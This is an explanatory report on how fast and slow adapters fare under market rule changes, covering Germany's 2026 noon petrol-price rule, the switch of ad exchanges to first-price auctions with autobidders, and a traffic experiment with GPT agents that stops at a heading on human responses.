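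### How soon traders changed their habits

Most of this evidence is about reaction speed. A delay of 3 milliseconds doesn't affect how soon a firm rewrites its program or a person changes strategy. But some of the studies give an idea of how soon different traders adapted.

In Canada, the traders who sent the most messages started cutting back in the last days of March 2012, before the fee applied. Malinova and colleagues suggest that firms may have been retraining their algorithms in advance. In April, institutions moved slightly towards market orders, which had become more profitable for them. Individuals didn't significantly change their mix of orders, although their limit orders were doing worse.

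After Alpha's redesign, the institutions that used it most also adapted. Anderson and colleagues found that by the end of 2015, these institutions were sending larger orders and spreading fewer of them across several exchanges, compared with institutions that used Alpha less.

Individuals may have been unable to notice that their returns had fallen. Their average return on limit orders fell by 3.6 basis points, or $1.80 on a $5,000 trade. That return typically varied by about 61 basis points across stocks and days, even when averaged over the whole group. With that much variation, a person would need around 1,100 independent trades to distinguish the fall from chance, which would take more than four years at one trade per working day.

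## What happens when a rule limits how often sellers can raise prices?

Since 1 April 2026, petrol stations in Germany may raise their prices only at noon, but may cut them at any time. The rule can delay a price increase by up to a day, whereas speed bumps on exchanges delay fast traders by a few milliseconds. The fast side in this market is the companies that set pump prices, often with software. Public price data don't show which prices software set or whether any of that software learns. The slow side is drivers, many of whom fill up only every week or two.

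### More than 20 price changes a day

Before the rule, the average station changed its prices 20 to 22 times a day, according to the government's answer to opposition MPs (Deutscher Bundestag, *Bilanz des Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpakets*, 2026). Stations raised prices sharply, undercut one another in small steps, and then raised prices again. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of these daily cycles had grown from one to seven or eight since 2013, when Germany began requiring stations to report price changes almost immediately to a public database that comparison apps use.

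There was also a slower pattern that a driver could learn. Siemroth (2026), in *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit*, averaged weekday prices across about 14,000 stations in February 2026. Petrol was most expensive at 7 am, at 187.9 cents a litre, and cheapest at 7 pm, at 178.1 cents. Many drivers did buy at the right end of the day, whether or not price was the reason. Rengier and Preetz (2026), in *Tackling High Fuel Prices*, put the busiest time for refuelling between 6 and 8 pm. (Both are lawyers who advised an oil company on the new law.)

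The smaller cycles were much harder to follow. Drivers complained that the price had changed again by the time they reached the station they had picked. Duso (2026), in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Professor Tomaso Duso für die öffentliche Anhörung*, told parliament that because of the frequent changes, people caught low prices less and less often when they refueled. Duso chairs the Monopolies Commission, which advises the government on competition.

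Pricing software, which became widely available to German fuel stations around 2017, probably contributed to high prices as well as frequent price changes. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only once every station had adopted the software. This suggests that the programs weakened competition with one another rather than simply outperforming slower rivals.

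### When a price cut is final until noon

If drivers know that prices will jump at noon, they can fill up at eleven, and stations may have to compete harder for them. But the rule also makes a noon price that is too low harder to correct than one that is too high, because a station can cut its price five minutes later but can't raise it for 24 hours.

*Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (Denter, 2026) models such a rule with one station and two periods, the first starting at noon. The station sells d − p units at price p, where d is the strength of demand. Suppose costs are zero and demand is low at noon (d = 4). In the second period, d is equally likely to stay at 4 or rise to a higher level. The table shows the results for two such higher levels.

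| Possible high demand | Noon rule? | Price at noon | Expected average price | Expected consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 2.00 | 2.50 | 7 |
| 8 | Yes | 2.67 | 2.50 | 9 |
| 20 | No | 2.00 | 4.00 | 28 |
| 20 | Yes | 10.00 | 8.00 | 26 |

In the first case, the station sets a higher starting price than it would like because demand might pick up. If demand does pick up, the price must stay at 2.67, though the station would otherwise have charged 4. The average price doesn't change, but buyers gain because petrol is cheaper when they want it most. In the second case, a busy period is so profitable that the station charges 10 from noon, and buyers are worse off.

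At a price of 10, however, nobody buys while demand is low. In Denter's model, the rule raises the average price only when the station sets a noon price so high that it sells nothing until demand rises or it cuts the price. German stations kept selling petrol in the afternoon, so this case describes them poorly, and any explanation for a rise in prices probably has to involve competition.

Obradovits (2014), in *Austrian-Style Gasoline Price Regulation*, includes it. That model has two stations and customers who search for prices, and Denter and Siemroth both cite it as showing that the rule can soften competition and harm consumers. Jung and colleagues add that predictable price changes may help sellers coordinate without any agreement. Under the old system, a station that raised its price first risked being the most expensive in the area until its rivals followed. The rule gives all of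 them the same moment to do it. (In the earlier model of sellers with different pricing speeds, too, a seller's inability to change its price soon helped to keep prices up.)

Siemroth's own model points the other way. Two stations compete for drivers who compare prices, and each also has local customers who don't. The price in any hour is

p = c + τ/λ

where c is the station's cost, τ reflects how costly it is for drivers to go to the other station, and λ is the share of drivers who compare prices. With c at 150 cents, the February prices imply a λ of about 0.74 at 7 am if everybody compares prices at 7 pm.

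Suppose the day consists of those two hours, with equal sales, and a rule forces the station to charge one price for both. The average λ is 0.87, which gives a price of 182.3 cents, compared with an average of 183.0 cents for the two separate prices. The rule saves drivers 0.7 cents on average because stations can no longer charge more when fewer people are comparing. Morning buyers pay 5.6 cents less and evening buyers pay 4.2 cents more.

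Siemroth analyzed the full day, using traffic counts to approximate sales, and found that 11 am would be the best time to allow price increases, with prices predicted to stay flat all day. Germany chose noon, only an hour later, but its prices have varied a lot during the day.

### What Austria's experience can tell Germany

Austria has had such a rule since 2011, also with increases at noon, and researchers still disagree about its effects. Becker, Pfeifer and Schweikert (2021) compared Austrian prices with a weighted mix of prices elsewhere and found that Austrian prices fell, especially for petrol. Siemroth cites another study with the same conclusion and a third with partial evidence that stations passed on cost changes faster. But in laboratory markets run by Haucap and Müller (2012), the rule tended to raise prices and profits. Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter (2025) found no statistically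 significant effect on prices, according to Rengier and Preetz. Siemroth says the same study suggests that an early fall in prices may have partly worn off.

Even a clear result from Austria might not apply to Germany. Austria's official comparison site shows only the cheapest half of prices, so a station that charges too much disappears from it. That gives stations a reason to cut prices soon after noon. Duso urged Germany to copy this feature too, but German apps still show every station's price.

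### The first two weeks

Jung and colleagues, from the research institutes ZEW and DICE, published the first evaluation in April 2026. They used prices from about 15,000 stations between 18 March and 15 April. They calculated each station's margin as the pump price minus taxes, fees and the three-day average wholesale price in the Amsterdam–Rotterdam–Antwerp area.

Their method is an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before a change and measures how far the later data depart from it:

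margin = station's usual level + β₁ × Post + β₂ × Trend + β₃ × (Post × Trend) + controls

Post is 0 before 1 April and 1 afterwards, so β₁ is the immediate jump. Trend counts days, and β₃ is the change in trend after the reform. The controls cover weekdays, public holidays and school holidays.

Petrol margins rose by 5.7 to 6.4 cents a litre, depending on the controls. With 19% value-added tax, a 6-cent increase in margin adds about 7 cents to the pump price, or €3.50 to a 50-litre tank. The diesel estimate was 2.3 cents with all the controls and wasn't statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval of about −2.6 to 7.3 cents doesn't rule out an effect as large as petrol's.

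Margins rose most at brands with fewer than 50 stations. At brands with 400 or more, the increase was 0.8 cents smaller but still well over 5 cents. ZEW's *The 12 O’Clock Fuel Regulation* suggests that the large brands may have raised margins less because they worry more about the competition authorities. Margins rose about 1.2 cents more at stations in southern Germany than at those in the west.

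The daily price pattern went from seven or eight peaks to one, just after noon. Prices now stay high until about 4 pm and are lowest between 7 am and noon. Compared with the change at midnight, margins fell by about 5 cents at 7 am and rose by about 4 cents at noon.

These figures don't show that mornings became cheaper than before the rule. If the increase at midnight was close to the all-day average of 6 cents, margins at 7 am were still about 1 cent higher than in March. Denter found that average posted prices were higher in every hour of the day in the two weeks after the reform than in the two weeks before it, although crude oil had become about a cent cheaper.

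### Did the rule cause the increase?

Every station in Germany came under the rule on the same day, so Jung and colleagues had no unaffected stations for comparison. They instead assumed that margins would otherwise have followed their March trend. The assumption is weak because the Iran war, which began on 28 February, had disrupted oil supplies, and Easter fell in the first week of the new rule.

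For diesel, the assumption clearly fails, because margins had swung by as much as 20 cents in the two weeks before the reform. Petrol margins had stayed within about 2 cents of their starting point, so a jump of 6 cents is hard to explain as ordinary variation. Two other measures also took effect on 1 April, but both strengthened the competition authority and should have lowered margins if they had any effect.

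It is less certain that stations kept the money. The gap between the pump price and the Rotterdam-area price includes whatever refiners and German wholesalers earn. The government told the Deutscher Bundestag that the gap between pump and wholesale prices rose on 1 April, peaked again on 8 April and then fell back to roughly its late-March level. The gap between wholesale petrol and crude oil, however, rose in early April and stayed up. If the government was using German wholesale prices, some of the 6 cents may have gone to companies further up the supply chain. The government gave no figures and was defending its own law, so its account raises doubt about who kept the money but does not provide another estimate.

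It is also unclear how long the increase lasted. In the day-by-day results, it peaked at about 8 cents in the first week, then settled slightly below 6. In the main model, the effect shrank by about 0.1 cents a day, which could easily be chance. But in the version that separates brands by size and includes all the controls, it shrank by 0.4 cents a day. At that rate, most of the jump, measured against a margin that was expected to keep rising, would have disappeared within the two weeks. Two weeks of data are too few to tell which estimate is more accurate.

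Early figures from the motoring association ADAC were no clearer. Denter quotes a press report that used them to show that petrol had risen by 9 cents since the reform. But on 21 April, Rathaus Bremen's *Preiskontrolle an Bremens Tankstellen* (2026) cited ADAC as saying that price levels had not changed significantly.

The economy ministry had a different objection, according to RTÉ's *German petrol price control law has backfired*. The study tracks the prices stations posted, but not how much fuel they sold at each price. If drivers moved to the cheaper hours, the average price they paid rose by less than the average posted price.

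Drivers could offset the price increase by buying more of their fuel in the morning, but the shift would have to be very large. Suppose petrol costs 10 cents less before noon than after. If the share of fuel sold in the morning rises from 30% to 50%, the average price paid falls by 2 cents. To cancel a 7-cent increase, drivers would have to move 70% of all fuel sales from the afternoon to the morning.

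Researchers could have answered several of these questions if the rule had been rolled out differently. Duso had proposed testing different reset times in different regions for a limited period, including times in the evening. Researchers could then have compared stations across regions while the same war and Easter holiday affected them all.

### Breaches and later evidence

Some stations also raised prices outside the permitted time. dpa's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* (2026) reports that the consumer service Mehr-Tanken found about 17,000 such increases at 2,995 of 15,240 stations between 1 April and 11 May. Its count excludes the period from 11:30 am to 12:30 pm to allow for reporting delays.

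The breaches were less serious than the headline figure suggests. The stations that broke the rule did so about six times each in six weeks. Each station could legally raise the price of each of three fuels once a day, so all the stations together could have made almost 1.9 million legal increases in that time. The breaches were too few to explain a general rise of 6 cents, and they didn't change the daily pattern.

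The independent stations' association blamed the law's design. A new price has to pass through the checkout system, payment terminals, price boards and pumps before it reaches the authorities, and a slow connection or a customer still filling up can delay it. So even a program that picks a price instantly may depend on slower equipment to put it into effect. This explains a delay of several minutes better than it explains a price increase at four in the afternoon.

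A breach can cost up to €100,000. But as of 30 June, the government of Lower Saxony had done no checks of its own and relied on the prices stations reported, according to the Niedersächsischer Landtag's *Höhere Kraftstoffpreise nur um 12 Uhr* (2026).

Later reports mostly agree that prices became steadier, but give little sign that they fell. The average station now changes its prices six or seven times a day. In July, the Federal Cartel Office's quarterly report, *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026), credited the rule with far fewer price swings. By September, dpa-AFX's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026) had described growing opposition, and the state of Schleswig-Holstein had brought the matter before the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states. n-tv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reported that drivers now knew the best time to refuel,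 but that prices hadn't fallen as hoped.

In an August survey by the independent stations' association, described in Express' *Wirkt preistreibend*, about two-thirds of respondents called for the rule's complete abolition, even though independent stations had seen the largest increases in margins. Higher margins per litre don't guarantee higher profits if customers go elsewhere or the system is expensive to run, and the April estimates may no longer have applied.

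The law requires an evaluation after one year, which will have to separate the rule's effects from those of a two-month fuel tax cut that began in May 2026. The government also plans to cap fuel prices from January 2027. RWI's *Geplanter Spritpreisdeckel würde vor allem tägliche Preisspitzen begrenzen* calculates that such a cap would have saved the average driver only about €2 to €5 a year in 2025 and 2026.

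### Which drivers could learn the new pattern?

The old system resembled a real-time electricity price, because a driver who wanted the best deal had to keep checking. The noon rule is closer to a time-of-use price, because a commuter can respond with a single decision to fill up on the way to work instead of on the way home. This should suit slow learners, as time-of-use prices did in the electricity trials.

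But the rule also made drivers' one useful habit, refuelling in the evening, more expensive. Refuelling peaked in the evening, when prices used to be lowest. Now evening prices are only slightly below the daily average, and the average itself has risen. Before the rule took effect, the price-comparison site benzinpreis.de predicted in *Neue 12-Uhr-Spritpreis-Regel* that business drivers who refuel in the morning would gain and private drivers who refuel after work would lose. The new daily price pattern fits that prediction, although higher margins overall may have left even the morning drivers no better off.

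The law required sellers to change their pricing on 1 April. Drivers had no deadline, and someone who fills up every two weeks would have bought petrol about once between the reform and the end of the study. Jung and colleagues therefore measured the effect after sellers had adapted but before most drivers had much chance to. If drivers later switched to filling up in the mornings, stations may have had to compete harder, and the long-run effect could be smaller than 6 cents.

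Nobody outside the industry can easily check whether they did, because Germany doesn't publish hourly fuel sales. Siemroth used traffic counts instead, but these are an imperfect guide because someone who drives to work every morning may never refuel then.

Some drivers can't choose when to refuel. Jung and colleagues give the example of long-distance travel, and the same applies to anyone whose tank is nearly empty at 1 pm. Under the old system, these drivers might have had to wait only an hour or two for the next price dip. Now the next really cheap period begins the following morning.

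Drivers who keep their old habits could lose further as others learn, whereas manual households in the electricity example stood to gain when their neighbours automated. In Siemroth's formula, the price depends on the share of customers who compare prices. If enough of them move to the morning that their share in the evening falls from 100% to 90%, the evening price rises by about 3 cents.

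## What happens in advertising auctions when some bidders adjust faster than others?

Drivers were the slow learners in the German petrol market, but in online display advertising, programs do the bidding, and some of them still took months to adapt to a new auction rule. When someone opens a web page, an ad exchange asks for bids on each ad space. Demand-side platforms, companies that bid on behalf of advertisers, all answer within milliseconds, but some learn faster than others. The studies of the rule change used data on bids and prices, which don't show whether a program learned a better bidding rule or somebody rewrote the program.

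### Why a first-price bidder should bid less

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's best strategy is to bid exactly what the ad is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so a bidder that bids full value gains nothing even when it wins. It should bid less, which is called bid shading. How much less depends on the competition, so the bidder has more to learn than in a second-price auction.

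Suppose there are two bidders, and each one's value for an ad is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If your rival bids half its value, a bid of b (up to 0.5) wins whenever the rival's value is below 2b, which happens with probability 2b. If the ad is worth v to you, your expected profit is

2b × (v − b)

which is highest at b = v/2. Both bidding half their value is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

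Suppose the exchange switches from second-price to first-price rules and only the fast bidder adapts. Against a rival who still bids full value, a bid of b wins with probability b. The expected profit, b × (v − b), is again highest at v/2, so the fast bidder halves its bids whether or not its rival has adapted. The table shows averages per auction.

| Rule and who shades | Seller's revenue | Fast bidder's profit | Slow bidder's profit |
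|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, nobody needs to | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| First-price, nobody | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| First-price, fast bidder only | 0.542 | 0.083 | 0 |
| First-price, both | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The seller's revenue doubles at first and then returns to where it started. While only one bidder has adapted, the slow one wins three-quarters of the auctions and makes no profit on any of them. The fast bidder makes half the profit it made under the old rule, because it keeps losing ads to a rival who overpays. Both bidders earn less during this transition, and most of what they lose goes to the seller. The rest, about 6% of the total value, is lost because ads sometimes go to the bidder who values them less.

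Revenue ends up the same under both rules because the example satisfies the conditions of the revenue equivalence theorem. Real advertisers differ too much to meet those conditions, so switching rules could raise or lower revenue in the long run.

### Four switches on one exchange

Publishers, who own the websites, had noticed that the highest bid was often far above the second-highest. Some exchanges raised their price floors, the lowest bids they would accept, to capture more of this gap, and advertisers suspected manipulation. First-price auctions seemed likely to solve both problems. Google announced its own switch to them in March 2019.

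In *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions*, Goke, Weintraub and colleagues (2021) used the fact that publishers on the exchange Xandr switched auction formats at different times. Their July 2026 revision compares price changes at publishers that switched with those at publishers that hadn't yet. A second method gives more weight to the comparison publishers and weeks that best matched the switching publishers before the switch.

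| Date of switch | Publishers that switched | Price rise, simple comparison | Price rise, weighted comparison | When the rise faded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 160 | 73% | 43% | Not within two months |
| September 2019 | 44 | 34% | 25% | After about two months |
| April 2020 | 15 | 41% | 25% | After one to four months, depending on the method |
| June 2020 | 1 | 63% | No clear rise | After about a month, in the simple comparison |

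The simple comparison covers the day after the switch, and the weighted one covers the following week. The weighted estimates are probably more reliable, since prices at some of the switching publishers were already following a different trend. The fading is less certain than the initial jump because, in some versions of the analysis, prices after the 2019 switch rose again after ten weeks. Goke and colleagues have no clear explanation for this rise.

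They interpret the pattern as bidders shading too little at first and then learning. If everyone had moved straight to the new equilibrium, prices would have settled immediately. Lack of notice can't explain the delay, because publishers told the demand-side platforms about the change and every bid request included the auction type. The rules were announced clearly, as Lucas advises, and in a form that software could read, but prices still took time to settle.

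After the 2017 switch, advertisers using Xandr's own bidding algorithm paid 39% more per ad at first, but the increase was no longer statistically significant after six days. Other bidders paid 84% more, and their increase lasted for the full 60 days. Xandr had coordinated the switch, so its programmers may have had more time to prepare as well as a better algorithm. The same gap appeared in 2019 and June 2020 but not in April 2020, when Xandr's bidder cut its purchases from those publishers by 80% and may have kept buying only the most valuable ads. Small bidders' prices rose most, but medium-sized bidders did better than large ones.

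### Had the bidders really learned?

Prices can return to normal even if the slow bidders haven't adapted. *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions* (Alcobendas and Zeithammer, 2023) examined individual bids on a platform that switched in early 2019. It followed 11 ads ("creatives") that four large bidders kept trying to place in the same spot on the same website. The data cover 19 million bids, from one month before the switch to three months after it.

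They needed to know what each ad space was worth to the bidder. Before the switch this was simple, because the best second-price bid equals the value. After it, they asked how high the value x would have to be for the bid to make sense. Let G(b) be the chance that a bid of b wins. A bidder who prefers b to a bid that is lower by s must have

G(b) × (x − b) > G(b − s) × (x − b + s)

which means that

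x > b + s × G(b − s) / (G(b) − G(b − s))

For example, suppose a bid of 50 cents wins 10% of the time and a bid of 40 cents would win 8%. The higher bid makes sense only if the ad space is worth more than 90 cents to the bidder. If the space is worth only 60 cents, as the same bidder's 60-cent bid under the old rule implied, then bidding 50 cents is too much. It yields an expected profit of 1 cent per auction, while bidding 40 would yield 1.6 cents.

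Alcobendas and Zeithammer conclude that bids were still too high for 8 of the 11 creatives. Average bids fell by only about 5%, and the average cost per ad rose by about 35%. Bidders behaved as if the ads had suddenly become at least 30% more valuable, and this figure did not trend downward over the three months. The result weakens somewhat if value is measured by the highest weekly average before the switch. On that stricter test, the value implied by the bids exceeded the earlier peak by at least 10% throughout the period for five creatives, and for over half of it for two more.

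Meanwhile, the website's revenue had returned to normal about five weeks after the switch. Other bidders may have shaded more or moved to other sites, or the same bidders may have adapted only on new ads. So the average price, like the pooled response in the first section's example, was a poor measure of whether all bidders had finished adjusting.

Alcobendas and Zeithammer found no consistent division between sophisticated and unsophisticated bidders. In the first month, one bidder cut its bids by about 30% on one creative and raised them by 24% on another. Their finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the results from Xandr, because Alcobendas and Zeithammer excluded a large bidder with corporate ties to the platform, the sort of bidder that adapted fastest on Xandr. They also chose creatives that ran for months, which most ads don't, and perhaps nobody was checking these old campaigns.

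Learning to shade is also harder than it looks. A bidder tends to bid low when its competitors do, so its records overstate how often low bids would win in auctions where it now bids high. To learn how often they would win there, it has to try different bids for similar ads. The auction theorists interviewed by AdExchanger recommend that exchanges share information about bids, which would make learning to shade easier.

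### What a short test measures

Before changing a rule everywhere, a platform often runs an A/B test, applying the new rule to some auctions and comparing them with the rest. Google tested first-price auctions on 10% of its Ad Manager inventory for a few months. Alcobendas and Zeithammer argue that such a test is likely to greatly overestimate the lasting revenue from first-price rules because it ends before bidders have adapted.

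Suppose the price rises by 34% on the day of the switch, as it did in September 2019, and the increase shrinks steadily to zero over 60 days. A two-week test would measure an average increase of 30%, but the average over the first year would be less than 3%.

Running a longer test on a small share of auctions might not solve the problem. If a bidder that doesn't shade its bids loses $1,000 a day when every auction is first-price, it loses about $100 a day when only a tenth are. Rewriting its software costs the same either way, so it has less reason to adapt during the test than after a full switch.

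A test that measures only the price of ads that sell can also mislead, because revenue can fall even when that price rises. In the month after the September 2019 switch, the average price at the switching publishers was 21% higher than in the month before, but they sold 43% fewer ads and their revenue fell by 31%. Revenue at the comparison publishers rose by 29%, though the new rule may not account for all of that difference. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* also mentions exchanges that reported significant losses after switching.

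When revenue rises for a while, advertisers pay for it. After the 2017 switch, the 160 publishers sold about 254 million ads a day at an average of 85 cents per thousand instead of 61, so advertisers paid about $61,000 a day more than the same number of ads would have cost at the old price. Advertisers whose bidding software adapted slowly paid the largest increase per ad. They may not have noticed, because overbidding also wins more auctions. The creatives that Alcobendas and Zeithammer followed won, on average, about twice as many auctions in the month after the switch as in the month before.

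### Bidders who want something different

Some differences between bidders remain however long the designer waits, because the bidders have different goals. In the standard theory, a manual bidder maximises the value of the ads it wins minus what it pays. An autobidder is a program that maximises the value it wins subject to a spending target, such as an average cost of $50 per sale.

Suppose a sale is worth $50 to an advertiser, which can buy ads that bring in ten sales at $20 each, ten more at $40 each and a final ten at $90 each. A manual bidder buys the first 20 sales for $600 and makes a profit of $400. An autobidder with a target average cost of $50 per sale buys all 30 for $1,500. This meets the target, but the autobidder pays $90 each for the last ten sales, which are worth only $50 each, and makes no profit overall.

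The two bidders also respond differently to a price change. If the cheapest sales rise from $20 to $30 each, the manual bidder still buys 20 sales. The autobidder can now buy only seven of the $90 sales within its target, fewer than before, even though their price hasn't changed. Slow adjustment doesn't cause this difference, so the manual bidder would never come to respond like the autobidder, however long a designer waited.

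Learning speed matters again when somebody has to choose the target. At the original prices, a target of $30 would have made the autobidder buy the same 20 sales as the manual bidder. But if the ten cheapest sales rise to $30 each and nobody changes the target, the autobidder buys only those ten and makes a profit of $200, instead of the $300 it could have made by buying 20. An outdated target does the same kind of damage as the outdated price floor in the repricer example.

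A person can chase sales up to a spending target and a program can maximise profit, so the division isn't strictly between people and programs either. *Utility Maximizer or Value Maximizer* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that advertisers behave much like pure value maximisers once they require a return of more than two or three times their spending. *Sponsored Search Auction Design Beyond Single Utility Maximization* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) allows for bidders in between, who ignore what they pay up to an allowance and count every dollar above it as a cost.

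### How much value can an auction lose?

An auction works well in this sense if each ad slot goes to the advertiser who values it most. *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2022) measures how badly it can fail using the price of anarchy, which is the total value in the worst equilibrium divided by the highest total value that any allocation could achieve. The table combines the paper's results with earlier ones.

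| Bidders | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| Manual bidders only | 0.865 | 1 |
| Autobidders only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.457 | 0.5 |

(The second-price figures assume that bidders avoid strategies that are never better than some alternative.)

An auction with two autobidders can lose nearly half the possible value. Suppose one ad is worth $100 to Anna's firm and nothing to Ben's, and another is worth $99 to Ben's firm and nothing to Anna's. Neither firm may pay more in total than the value it receives. Anna's autobidder gets the first ad for free because no one else bids on it, so it can bid $100 for the second. Ben's autobidder can't outbid it without paying more than $99, so the total value is $100 instead of $199. Anna's firm gains nothing from the second ad, but its autobidder isn't designed to save money. If that ad were worth a few cents to Anna's firm,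 the autobidder would gain value by buying it, and the total would hardly change.

With autobidders only, the value that bidders receive is always at least half of the best possible total. Each autobidder could bid its full value for every ad without breaking its target. If it does so and still loses an ad that it values more than any other bidder does, the winner must be paying at least that value. So the value that bidders receive plus the payments they make is at least as large as the best possible total. Payments can't exceed the value received, so that value must be at least half of the best total.

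Adding manual bidders lowers the guarantee in first-price auctions. A likely reason is that manual bidders shade, so an autobidder with room in its target can keep ads away from them more cheaply than from a rival who would bid full value. The exact figure is the lowest value of

(1 + t ln t) / (2 − t + t ln t)

for t between 0 and 1, which occurs at a t of about 0.16.

These are worst cases, so a mixed auction won't typically lose more than half its value. They also describe equilibria, in which every bidder has already found its best strategy. The drop from 0.865 to 0.457 therefore comes entirely from what bidders want, and faster learning by the manual bidders wouldn't remove it.

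A seller who knows roughly what the ads are worth can improve the outcome with price floors. With a floor of $90 on both ads, Anna's autobidder would spend $90 on the first and could no longer afford the second, so Ben's would get it. Deng and colleagues prove that floors based on machine-learned estimates of value raise the guarantee towards 1 as the estimates improve. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) extends such results to bidders with limited budgets.

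### An auction built for both kinds of bidder

Lv and colleagues design an auction for search results, where several ads appear in slots and the higher slots get more clicks. If the platform knows which bidders are manual and which are autobidders, it can rank them all by value and charge the two groups differently. Manual bidders pay the value that the bidders below them lose because of their presence, and autobidders pay the next-highest bid. Every bidder then does best by reporting its value truthfully, and the bidders with higher values get the higher slots.

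An autobidder may pay more than a manual bidder would for the same slot, so it has a reason to pose as one. Lv and colleagues therefore give each slot a single price per click, regardless of who takes it. That price is the higher of the two that the payment rules imply from the bidders below the slot. The auction first places the autobidders in the lowest slots in order of value. Then each manual bidder, starting with the one that values a click least, takes the slot that gives it the most profit, and anyone already in that slot or above it moves up one.

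In one example, three autobidders value a click at 6, 7 and 8, and two manual bidders value it at 9 and 10. The four slots have click rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

| Slot's click rate | Winner | Value per click | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Manual bidder | 10 | 8 |
| 30% | Autobidder | 8 | 7.67 |
| 20% | Manual bidder | 9 | 7 |
| 10% | Autobidder | 7 | 6 |

The manual bidder with a value of 9 ends up below an autobidder with a value of 8. When the manual bidder chose its slot, the next one up was priced at 8 and would have earned it 0.3 per viewer, so it took the cheaper slot, where it makes 0.4. The autobidder buys as many clicks as it can afford, so it moves up. The total value is 8.9, compared with 9.0 if the auction had ranked everyone by value.

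In general, this auction achieves at least half of the best total value, and no bidder gains by misreporting its value or its type. Lv and colleagues also prove that no auction with these properties can guarantee more than four-fifths. The platform gives up some value so that it doesn't have to know who is using an autobidder. (*Should people and AI agents face separate rules?* takes up a related cost, the revenue lost by charging both kinds one price, which *Revenue Guarantee of Anonymous Pricing for Mixed Bidders* (2026) examines.)

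### Automated bidding in 2026

Deng and colleagues cite a 2020 estimate that autobidding accounted for more than 80% of online advertising traffic. But some advertisers still bid manually. Rijo (2026), in *Google Ads gains new-customer-only bidding for Manual CPC campaigns*, reports that in November Google was still adding features for advertisers who set their own price per click.

Google's automated version, Smart Bidding, uses machine learning to choose a bid for each auction from more than 20 signals (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Smart Bidding*). The advertiser supplies a goal, such as an average cost per sale. In October 2026, Google's Tal Akabas said that changing the target on a steady campaign doesn't start a new learning period, because bids scale in proportion to the target (Rijo, 2026, *Google Ads PM says target or budget changes cause no learning period*). Raising a target from $30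 to $36 would thus raise bids by about 20%. The speed of this reaction doesn't tell us how soon the same software would adapt to a new auction format. The switches studied above all took place between 2017 and 2020, and Alcobendas and Zeithammer expect that bidding programs have become much more sophisticated since then.

Advertisers may now have to adapt to changes in the autobidder. In June 2026, Google announced that it would change how Smart Bidding treats campaigns with limited budgets from 17 August (Osmundson, *Google Ads Bidding Changes*, 2026). Some of these campaigns had been beating their targets. *Google optimises its own revenue. Advertisers have to optimise theirs* (Rijo, 2026) gives the example of a campaign that earns $4 in sales for every $1 of advertising against a target of $2, and says that the change pulls it back towards $2. If the return fell all the way to the target,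 $1,000 of advertising would bring in $2,000 of sales instead of $4,000. An advertiser who had entered $2 as a minimum, expecting the software to beat it, had about two months to notice and set a higher target.

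## What have experiments with people and AI agents under the same rule found?

In an experiment, unlike in the advertising data, researchers choose the agents and know what they can learn. In the most direct test so far, from September 2026, Ezaki and colleagues put people and GPT agents on the same two simulated roads. The people adapted to the agents within a session of about 15 minutes, but the agents didn't adapt.

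### A warning that kept agents on the crowded road

Each morning in this game, N commuters choose between two identical roads. If n of them take a road, the trip on it lasts

20 + 80n/N minutes

If commuters split evenly between the two roads, everyone's trip takes 60 minutes and nobody can save time by switching alone. If everyone takes the same road, the trip takes 100 minutes. When a share p of the commuters takes one road, the average trip takes 60 + 160(p − ½)² minutes.

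The main simulations used 50 agents, all running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini with its reasoning mode off. Each agent made a new decision every day based on a prompt that contained the rules, its own last five trips and a traffic message. Ezaki and colleagues also used the prompt to ask each agent to consider how other drivers might react. They compared four messages over 60 days.

| Daily message | Average trip (minutes) | Agents changing road each day |
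|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 99% |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 | 66% |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 | 71% |
| The same tip plus a warning | 95 | 7% |

Without a message, agents that had a slow trip switched roads, so almost all of them moved back and forth together. With the tip, they split fairly evenly between the roads. The warning added one sentence saying that many drivers would probably see the tip and switch, so the recommended road might become congested.

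Suppose 48 agents took Route A yesterday and two took Route B. The message recommends B and predicts a rush to it. An agent on A that expects the others to leave will stay, because A should soon be clear. Since all the agents run on the same model, nearly all of them stay. The prediction itself prevents the rush, so A is jammed again and the agents get the same message the next morning. In one run, 89% of the reasons agents gave mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, although these explanations may not reflect how the model decides.

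None of the ten simulated populations corrected the mistake within 100 days, even though an agent that switched roads on its own would have saved more than an hour. In smaller groups of 20, the few agents that tried the emptier road had a quick trip but almost always went back to the crowded one the next day. Showing agents their full travel history instead of five days made no difference.

On day 31, however, the researchers replaced the tip and warning with the previous day's travel times. At least 96% of the agents took the formerly empty road that same day, and the jam moved there. Trips averaged 67 to 74 minutes between days 36 and 50. These agents react quickly to a new message, but under the warning they showed no sign of learning from their own results.

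Learning alone wouldn't guarantee a good outcome either. The researchers also simulated drivers using a simple learning program that kept a running estimate of the travel time on each road. These drivers averaged 61 minutes without a message, but 91 minutes when they received the previous day's travel times, because they then kept switching roads at the same time.

### How people responded to the agents

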